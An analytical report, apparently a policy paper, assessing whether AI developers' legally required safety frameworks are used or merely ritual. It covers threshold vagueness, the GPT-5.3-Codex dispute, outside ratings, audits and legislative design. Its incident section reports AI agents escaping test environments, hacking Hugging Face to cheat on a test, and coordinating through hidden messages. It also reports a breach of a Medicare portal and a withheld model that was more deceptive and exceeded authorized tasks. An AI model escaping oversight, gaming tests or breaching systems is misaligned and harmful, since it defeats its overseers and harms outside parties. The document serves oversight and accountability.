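| Anthropic | Risk tiers, mostly without numbers | A Responsible Scaling Officer has a defined role | The company considers a pause, depending partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | Three tiers for each of three risks, without published test scores | A Safety Advisory Group advises, and leaders can override it | The remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels without numbers | "The appropriate governance function" | That function has not accepted the remaining risk |
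| Meta | Undisclosed | The board has no stated power over releases | Earlier promises to pause have weakened |
| xAI | Two numerical limits | Unnamed "risk owners" | The model exceeds a limit, unless xAI judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |

OpenAI defines its tiers fairly concretely by what a model can do. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives someone with only basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test results suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but it does not publish those results in the framework. An outsider can understand the danger OpenAI has in mind but may not be able to tell whether a particular model has reached a tier.

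Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is vaguer. A model reaches its cyber threshold when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn the company before a model becomes that capable. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the danger level and that its risks are acceptable, the company may raise the alert threshold. That could be a sensible correction to an oversensitive test, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has reached it, and an outsider who never saw the original threshold could not object.

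xAI is the exception, because it publishes numbers. xAI (2025) will deploy a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry, and if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's normal answers with those it gives under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49 of 100 such tests would pass. The limit of 1 in 20 sounds stricter but may allow a good deal. Suppose a model answers 4 percent of restricted questions, and that each rewording of a question has an independent 4 percent chance of success. A user who tried 30 rewordings would have about a 71 percent chance of getting an answer:

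1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71

Real attempts would not be independent, and xAI also uses filters and can cut off accounts. But the limit counts every answer equally, however dangerous it is. xAI also says the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the framework does not tie a failed test to any decision.

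These documents mostly confirm the prediction that few companies would name a measurable result that would stop a release. xAI named two, but it kept the right to release anyway.

The frameworks are also vague about who can stop a launch. Google's governance section is a single paragraph that says the company has allocated responsibilities clearly but doesn't name anyone who holds them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls the section thin. OpenAI's legal framework lists seven people or groups who may propose changes to it, including the company's general counsel and head of preparedness, but doesn't name anyone who can stop a launch.

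Companies describe security in much more detail than loss of control. Google matches its thresholds to security levels from the research organization RAND, and gives examples such as background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats and round-the-clock response. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to model weights. For loss of control, OpenAI calls most of its tiers "exploratory", and xAI relies on training its models to be honest and telling them not to deceive users. This fits the prediction that promises would be most specific where keeping them benefits the company. Google is a partial exception, because once a model can get around basic oversight, the company will periodically assess the risk of using it internally and, if necessary, monitor the reasoning it writes out as it works.

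### Borrowed wording

Some of the new text comes almost directly from the laws. OpenAI describes its framework in the words of the definition in California's SB 53. The law also requires companies to describe internal governance practices that ensure they implement their processes, and both Google and OpenAI respond by restating the requirement. Google says it has a governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation of the processes" in its framework, and OpenAI's answer is much the same.

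OpenAI says its definition includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", a paraphrase of SB 53 that leaves out the serious injuries the law also counts. The omission probably has no legal effect, since OpenAI says elsewhere that it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

OpenAI and Google also share wording. Both say they use evaluations to "test the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling". On manipulation, OpenAI writes that its approach is "subject to further research and may be substantially changed over time", and Google uses the same phrase with one extra comma. Google's version appeared about six weeks before OpenAI's. The sentences are boilerplate whether or not the companies drew on a common source, such as an industry template or each other's earlier drafts.

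Copying is less worrying where the copied wording introduces specific measures that an auditor could check. OpenAI's security table has a row on "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", a phrase that comes from the European Code and that Google also uses. OpenAI then says it limits access to authorized staff, reviews their permissions regularly and restricts how fast they can query the system.

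xAI's framework contains a different sign of weak attention. In the middle of a sentence about a biology test, the text breaks off for a footnote and what seems to be a page number from an earlier version, then resumes. Another sentence lists deception and sycophancy twice. Such slips do not prove that nobody uses the document, but they suggest that nobody read it carefully before xAI declared that it complied with the law.

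### What changed between versions

The clearest change has been in developers' promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided commitments to pause on their own as a model approached a danger level. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky model. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

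GovAI, a research group on AI governance, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. A promise to stop alone while rivals continue might have been such a commitment. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

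Anthropic now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, as well as reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Its new policy also provides for outside review of those reports. These additions make the company's reasoning easier to examine, but they do not specify when it should stop.

Google both tightened and loosened its framework. Version 3.1 added lower capability levels, so that some precautions begin before a model could cause severe harm, and raised the recommended security level for dangerous models. But it also lets Google accept security that only matches what other companies apply to similar models, and a release counts as less dangerous if comparable models with weak safeguards are already available.

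This evidence supports the prediction that revisions would loosen promises to delay more often than they tightened them, but not the idea that companies would leave their frameworks untouched. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The rewrite followed in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8. A company that revises a document this often is at least paying attention to it, but outsiders then have to assess a policy that keeps changing.

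### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it could help cause significant harm through cyberattacks. As Nolan reported, the framework requires special safeguards at that level, meant to prevent a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, and accused it of breaking SB 53.

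The Midas Project thought a high cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI said they were required only if the high rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI admitted the wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

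OpenAI's position relied on both its interpretation and the factual claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company based this claim on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

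The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. It could have clarified the clause before it knew which model would be affected, or at least before releasing that model. Instead, it chose the meaning in the release documents, when the other meaning would have been most burdensome. Ambiguities often go unnoticed until somebody has to apply a rule, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But if OpenAI was unsure about both the wording and the measurement, it could have applied the safeguards anyway. In its later legal framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

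A representative of California's Attorney General told Fortune in February that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nearly ten months later, no case over the model has become public. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong and that the model had the disputed ability, which the company could not measure. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect OpenAI's claim to have complied but not a failure to follow the framework.

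The next such dispute might be even harder to bring, because the legal framework that OpenAI published in May does not contain the disputed clause. It describes the cybersecurity tiers and promises "appropriate" safeguards, but does not require particular protections against a rogue model at any tier. The clause may still be in the Preparedness Framework, but the state would first have to show that that document is binding.

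The wider record shows just as little enforcement. No fine under SB 53 has become public, and when California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws. That matches the prediction, though eleven months is a short time to investigate and punish a company. Europe may act sooner. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

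### The break-ins that SB 53 did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an internal test at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), two models exploited a security flaw to escape their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had worked together by leaving messages for each other, without human involvement.

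California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, and nobody was hurt.

The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, seems to fit the incident better. A model that escapes from a test has got around a control, but to qualify it must also have used deception against the developer, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and state officials evidently did not think the incident qualified.

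In another break-in, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. California's SB 53 would probably not have helped the government learn sooner, because this breach too involved no reported injury, and under that law developers report to a state office, not to the victim.

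OpenAI may have mentioned the risk of such escapes in the summaries on internal use of models that SB 53 requires, but these are confidential, so nobody outside the company and the state government can tell. The public framework reveals little, since OpenAI applies its risk process to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The documents were therefore weakest on internal use, the stage of development in which the July attack began.

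State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI asked in August for the law to require monitoring of models during development. Legislators chose the narrow categories, so this failure is stronger evidence about the statute than about how seriously the company took its framework.

### Outside ratings

Two groups have graded the frameworks. One is SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues evaluated twelve frameworks there in a December 2025 study. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, so a company or a skeptical reader can dispute any of them. Cohere had the lowest total, 8 percent, compared with 34 percent for Anthropic.

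The governance results are especially relevant to whether anyone at a company has to use its framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic, at 75 percent, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that combined its competitors' best practices would have scored 75 percent on governance, while the median was 20 percent. This was the largest gap among the four areas, which suggests that companies were leaving out things they already knew how to do.

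The study measured whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or whether staff kept it. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful to companies developing their own methods than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account. Most of the frameworks predated SB 53, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law's effects.

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers evidence up to June 3. It used 37 indicators in six areas, four of them about safety frameworks. Seven experts read the evidence, including five of the nine companies' answers to a questionnaire, and graded each company in each area.

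| Developer | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose while the companies were publishing new frameworks. That is weak evidence about the law, because the index covers many other things. The institute also added indicators for military use and for harm caused by companies' products, and these additions alone could have lowered some grades.

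The grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute is also an advocacy group, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its criticisms of particular clauses are more useful than its letter grades because readers can check them against the documents. The documents for Google and xAI support those criticisms well.

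Neither rating shows whether a framework is a ritual, since a company with a vague framework might still do careful work. Companies also have no official standard to meet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail frameworks should have as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

### What reviewers learn in private

Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low. METR, which evaluates frontier models, examined that conclusion in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's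 safeguards or training.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is the best evidence so far of a gap between what a developer publishes and how the developer operates. Readers who relied on the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone, since the company gave METR the material and let it publish an unflattering conclusion. Anthropic's reports and METR's access both came from the company's voluntary policy, and SB 53 required neither. A reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation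 can also lose access.

Such a review works only if employees talk frankly to the reviewers. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

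The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record does not show what information the researchers shared or which rules covered it, so an outsider cannot say who is right. A company may have good reason to control how staff share confidential material, even with a trusted evaluator. But whoever is right, other researchers who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. SB 53 offers them little reassurance, because it protects reports made to government authorities or through certain channels inside the company, and a report to METR is neither.

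Earlier in the year, Anthropic had taken a more encouraging step by expanding the ways employees can report a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy and letting them ask informally whether something might be one. The informal route could matter because an engineer with a doubt may not be ready to make an accusation. The company has not shown how often employees use it.

### Models that companies held back

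A framework is useful when it changes a decision, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic made decisions that delayed their work. On September 28, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

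OpenAI gave up a planned product after a bad test result, which is strong evidence that its safety testing is not a ritual. It is less clear whether the legally required framework influenced the decision. In that framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and this rule could cover a deceptive model. But the framework's tiers for loss of control mostly describe capabilities, such as evading detection, while the reported problem was how the model tended to behave. Jain referred to company standards, which could mean the legal framework, the Preparedness Framework or an unpublished set of tests. Commercial caution is another possible explanation, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the July attack had already brought OpenAI a lot of attention.

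The laws make this question hard to answer. A developer must produce a transparency report for California, and a Model Report for the EU, only when it releases a model. Developers therefore have the least duty to explain a decision to withhold a model, which is the kind of decision that would best show a framework working.

An earlier episode has a clearer link to a written threshold. In August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company then paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, and the third cybersecurity tier in the legal framework describes much the same ability, so OpenAI had published the threshold before it announced the result. It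 also said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

This comes closest to contradicting the prediction that no framework would change a release, but OpenAI held up only some internal work, not a release. The company had also suffered a humiliating escape a month earlier, so it might have tightened security then even without a threshold. Minutes of the decision, or an account from someone who argued against it, would help separate the two causes.

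In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. This was the clearest case that year of a legal rule stopping a model, and it did not involve a safety framework. Officials could order the suspension without finding that Anthropic had broken a promise. No official has the power to give such an order under SB 53.

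On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

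Waiting for better filters is the kind of step a framework is supposed to require, but Amodei's stated reasons do not show that either of Anthropic's frameworks made the company wait. He said no incident had prompted the training delay. The topics listed in SB 53 include releases, internal use, security and incidents, but not when a developer should begin training. The delay may also have little practical effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

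Still, Anthropic delayed without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In the first half of the year, every major developer that endorsed a pause had said it would pause only if others did too. Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause alone nine months before the delay, so a reader who knew only its frameworks would have expected it not to act alone.

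## Design features that kept required plans in use

Anthropic's delay in November reflected the judgment of the people then running the company, and different leaders might not have delayed. A law can try to make such decisions depend less on who is in charge, and nine design features could help. Past plans that people used tended to have several of these features, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

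### Does formal planning help at all?

Research on planning in general is mildly encouraging. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between strategic planning and performance was 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27), between the conventional benchmarks of 0.1 for small and 0.3 for moderate. Differences in planning therefore account for about 5 percent of the variation in performance.

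The link was strongest for formal planning, in which an organization systematically analyzes its situation and then sets goals and plans. It was significantly weaker in studies that measured how widely an organization involved people in planning. Planning was also linked much more strongly to reaching goals than to efficiency. Public and private organizations did not differ significantly, which mildly supports applying lessons from federal agencies to companies.

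The true effect may be smaller. Most of the studies took their data on planning and performance from the same source, often a single survey, and people who are proud of their organization may rate both highly. For formal planning at American companies, with performance measured as reaching goals, the statistical model's estimate of the effect is 0.42 when the data come from one source and about 0.25 when they come from several. Journals may also have published only the positive results. One test showed no sign of this, but another showed a significant problem.

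George and colleagues did not compare organizations that had to plan with those that chose to, so their analysis cannot show how well compulsory planning works. They suggest that planning may work less well when an organization adopts it under pressure or to look legitimate, and a developer subject to SB 53 may be planning for both reasons. Successful organizations also have more resources for planning, so some of the correlation may arise because good performance leads to planning. Findings about profits or public services are weak evidence about preventing a catastrophe. The evidence for each design feature therefore has to come mainly from the record of required plans.

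### A named official who has to use the plan

When one person is responsible for a goal, leaders know whom to question if progress falls short. GPRAMA gave each priority goal a named leader, whereas the British defense ministry left the Nimrod safety case to a relatively junior official. The evidence for this feature is only moderate, because Congress introduced goal leaders and quarterly reviews in the same act and nobody has separated their effects.

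At an AI developer, the official would need the power to hold up a launch, because without it the appointment would itself be a ritual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further duty. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and a senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response to their findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report its progress, so the official could not simply ignore them.

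### Recurring review meetings

GPRAMA's quarterly reviews are the best-studied feature. The evidence that they led managers to use performance data is moderate because it relies on managers' own reports.

A review becomes a ritual when staff present the same slides each quarter and nobody leaves with a task. This can show in the minutes, because in a working review staff record decisions, and at the next one they check whether anyone carried them out.

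A quarterly schedule would also be too slow for some of an AI developer's decisions, since the company might release two models between meetings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors review each area as often as its pace of change requires. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for models' day-to-day behavior. The same schedule would make sense for a company's own reviews.

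### A reviewer able to reject the plan

Living wills provide the strongest evidence for any of the nine features, because most of the banks corrected specific faults after both agencies rejected their plans. However, this evidence comes from one comparison without a control group.

The power to reject a plan works best when a reviewer can use it in small steps, as the banking agencies could. A regulator whose only option was to withdraw a model used by millions of people would probably hesitate to do it except in an emergency.

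Reviewers can also review plans superficially, as the Nimrod's reviewers did, or lack the training to judge them, as many meat inspectors did. An understaffed office with the power to reject frameworks would probably check only that each one had all ten headings.

### A decision that depends on the plan

Wells Fargo faced limits on its expansion until it fixed its living will, whereas missing the deadline for a National Security Strategy had few consequences for the White House. The evidence that such consequences keep plans in use is moderate. It overlaps with the evidence for a reviewer's power to reject plans, because the agencies' rejection of the bank's plan triggered the restrictions.

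The usual way to defeat this feature is to decide on the launch before the safety review. If a company has already announced a launch date, everyone at the review knows they have to approve it. An auditor with access to the records can check the order of events. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a fairly thorough audit could, for example, conclude that the auditors had repeated the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

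### Few and checkable commitments

GPRAMA required agencies to set a small number of priorities because leaders can follow five goals more easily than fifty. Outsiders also need something definite to check. The law listed 17 items for the Quadrennial Defense Review, so GAO could identify exactly which ones were missing, but the list did not ensure that the Pentagon supplied them.

The evidence on precise targets is mixed. English hospitals and ambulance services responded strongly to a few of them, partly by improving and partly by gaming them. One remedy for gaming is to let the reviewer choose some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures, not only confirm results on those a company has selected. A developer that knows an auditor will use 10 of 50 possible tests, but not which 10, has to prepare for all 50.

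### An independent parallel assessment

An independent assessor can measure an organization's results again instead of relying on the organization's account of them. The Department of Agriculture inspected hazard plans and also tested meat for salmonella. In England, a survey of patients showed much worse performance in emergency departments than the official figures did.

There is good evidence that this feature exposes faults, but much weaker evidence that anyone then fixes them. Successive commissions on the National Defense Strategy repeated warnings that the Pentagon had already heard, so the feature works best alongside a reviewer who can insist on changes.

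An assessor who needs the client's goodwill may also become too friendly. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money.

### A confidential full version beside a public summary

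A confidential version lets an organization admit weaknesses that it could not safely publish. Massachusetts factories wrote confidential plans, and pollution fell for several years in states with such planning laws. But nobody compared confidential plans with public ones, so this is weak evidence that confidentiality helped. A confidential version can also leave gaps, as the Pentagon's classified supplement did in 2010.

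The summary could end up promoting the company while the full version goes unread. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safeguard for evaluators' reports. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether the missing passages matter to the conclusions. The public would then know whether a deletion hid something important, even without knowing what the passage contained.

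### Protection for staff who report breaches

None of the past cases directly tests whether legal protection leads workers to report what they know. The crews and mechanics who worked on the Nimrod knew more about its leaks than the contractors did, which shows that the people who write a safety case may not have the most useful knowledge. But the case does not show that legal protection would have brought that knowledge out. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation and other safety-critical industries that safety reporting requires independence and protection from retaliation. This is plausible, but it is a general lesson rather than a measured effect.

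A reporting channel can easily become a ritual, because a company can present a lack of reports as proof that nothing is wrong. Data on how many reports staff made, how quickly someone answered them and what changed as a result would be more informative.

### Scheduled revision

Little evidence suggests that revising plans on a fixed schedule keeps them in use. Presidents have mostly ignored the yearly deadline for the National Security Strategy, companies reuse last year's risk factors, and federal agencies had to update their strategic plans in 2000, just before a new president made them obsolete. Staff who must revise a plan only because the year has ended may change little more than the dates.

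Revising a plan when circumstances change makes more sense. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Sections of a safety framework could expire in the same way. If a section assumed that no model could work unsupervised for a day, it would expire as soon as one could.

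### Which features the laws have

| Feature | Evidence | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named official | Moderate | Company describes its governance | Same, "in detail" | Auditor checks that senior staff have real authority | Company must assign responsibility at every level |
| Recurring review meetings | Moderate | None required on the framework | None required | None required on the framework | Yearly assessment, but no set meeting |
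| Reviewer able to reject | Strongest | None | None, though the new office can make rules | None; the auditor only reports | Commission can fine companies and order recalls |
| Decision that depends on it | Moderate | Only as the company writes it | Same | Same | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| Few, checkable commitments | Mixed | Ten topics, no set limits | Same | Same | Measurable risk tiers that the company chooses |
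| Independent assessment | Good at finding faults, weak at fixing them | Company describes its use of outsiders | Same | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test models |
| Confidential full version | Weak | Company keeps it | Company keeps it, unless the office makes a rule | Auditor sees it | AI Office receives it |
| Protection for staff | Little direct evidence | For some staff | Dropped from the bill | As California | EU whistleblower law applies |
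| Scheduled revision | Weak | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, plus updates to Model Reports |

All four regimes require yearly revision, which is among the features with the weakest evidence behind them. The power to reject a framework has the strongest evidence, but no state has given it to anyone. Legislators may have found it easier to agree on a revision date than on who should hold that power.

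### Audits in Illinois and rules for auditors in California

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an auditor in Illinois must list each material departure from the law, give the developer's reasons and recommend improvements where needed. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report.

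Those rules should make a careless audit easier to spot. But an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework will find fewer departures if the framework promises very little. Without minimum standards for what a framework must contain, audits could give companies another reason to keep theirs vague.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit and sent the results to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the requirement, along with similar ones in several other AI bills. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct an audit and what standards auditors should apply.

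Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, begin to supply those rules. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems. In the June version of the bill, a state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one based on emerging best practice. Only the verification organizations, as specially qualified auditors, would have assessed companies against the more demanding set. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says these organizations will review models for safety risks and "make recommendations", which is a much weaker power than rejection.

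AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The state must create a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not conduct audits covered by the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An early version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred auditors from having any financial interest in a client beyond the fee, from taking a job with a client within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

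These laws mainly set rules for auditors and do not require frontier developers to hire one. They could still matter a great deal if California later requires audits, because the state would already have standards and a list of auditors allowed to apply them.

### California's November recommendations

That requirement may come soon. In September Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and the state published the resulting report on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals:

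- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company set its own.
- Independent reviewers would test and verify safety throughout a model's training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

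These proposals address the largest gaps in SB 53. State standards would give reviewers something to check besides the company's own promises, and review during training could reveal problems like the July escape at OpenAI before a model is released. The shutdown power is less useful against a vague framework, because an official would probably save it for an emergency. California would also need intermediate penalties, such as barring a developer from releasing its next model until it corrects its framework.

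Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). One bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

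### A draft bill in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would have required large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organization for an independent review twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Unlike the Illinois audits, these reviews would have judged both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A federal center would have received the results, referred cases to the Attorney General and disciplined reviewers who failed in their duties.

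### What access a real review needs

What an auditor can find depends on how much the company lets them see. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance and give very uncertain estimates of what each would cost.

| Level | Time and evidence | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; mostly the company's statements | Glaring gaps and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
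| 2 | Months; mostly evidence the auditors gather | Sloppiness, and broken policies in the areas examined | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years of continuous access | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous access, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

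Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even level 1.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most for detecting decoupling. Corvid, the invented company whose outside testers started a week after release, could pass a level 1 audit because its documents were in order. At level 2, auditors would compare the testers' start date with the release date, which requires staff interviews and internal records such as meeting notes and decision logs. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should assume the worst if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records.

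Two early reviews show how much access can matter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly examine important infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

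The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised to do so on a continuing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal. A promise to publish regular reports is easier to check than most promises in the frameworks, because outsiders can see whether a report appears.

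### What makes a reviewer independent

Embedded evaluators would see a lot, but people who work beside a company's staff every day may start to share their assumptions. The Nimrod's reviewers already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had no need to conceal anything. Rotating evaluators or using two organizations might reduce this risk.

A more obvious problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Illinois prohibits fees that depend on an audit's findings, but it leaves this arrangement in place. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an audit firm. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, a state could collect a fee from every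 developer and assign the auditors itself.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body's checks could also become a ritual if it only confirmed that auditors had completed their forms, so it would have to repeat some of their tests.

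### The objections

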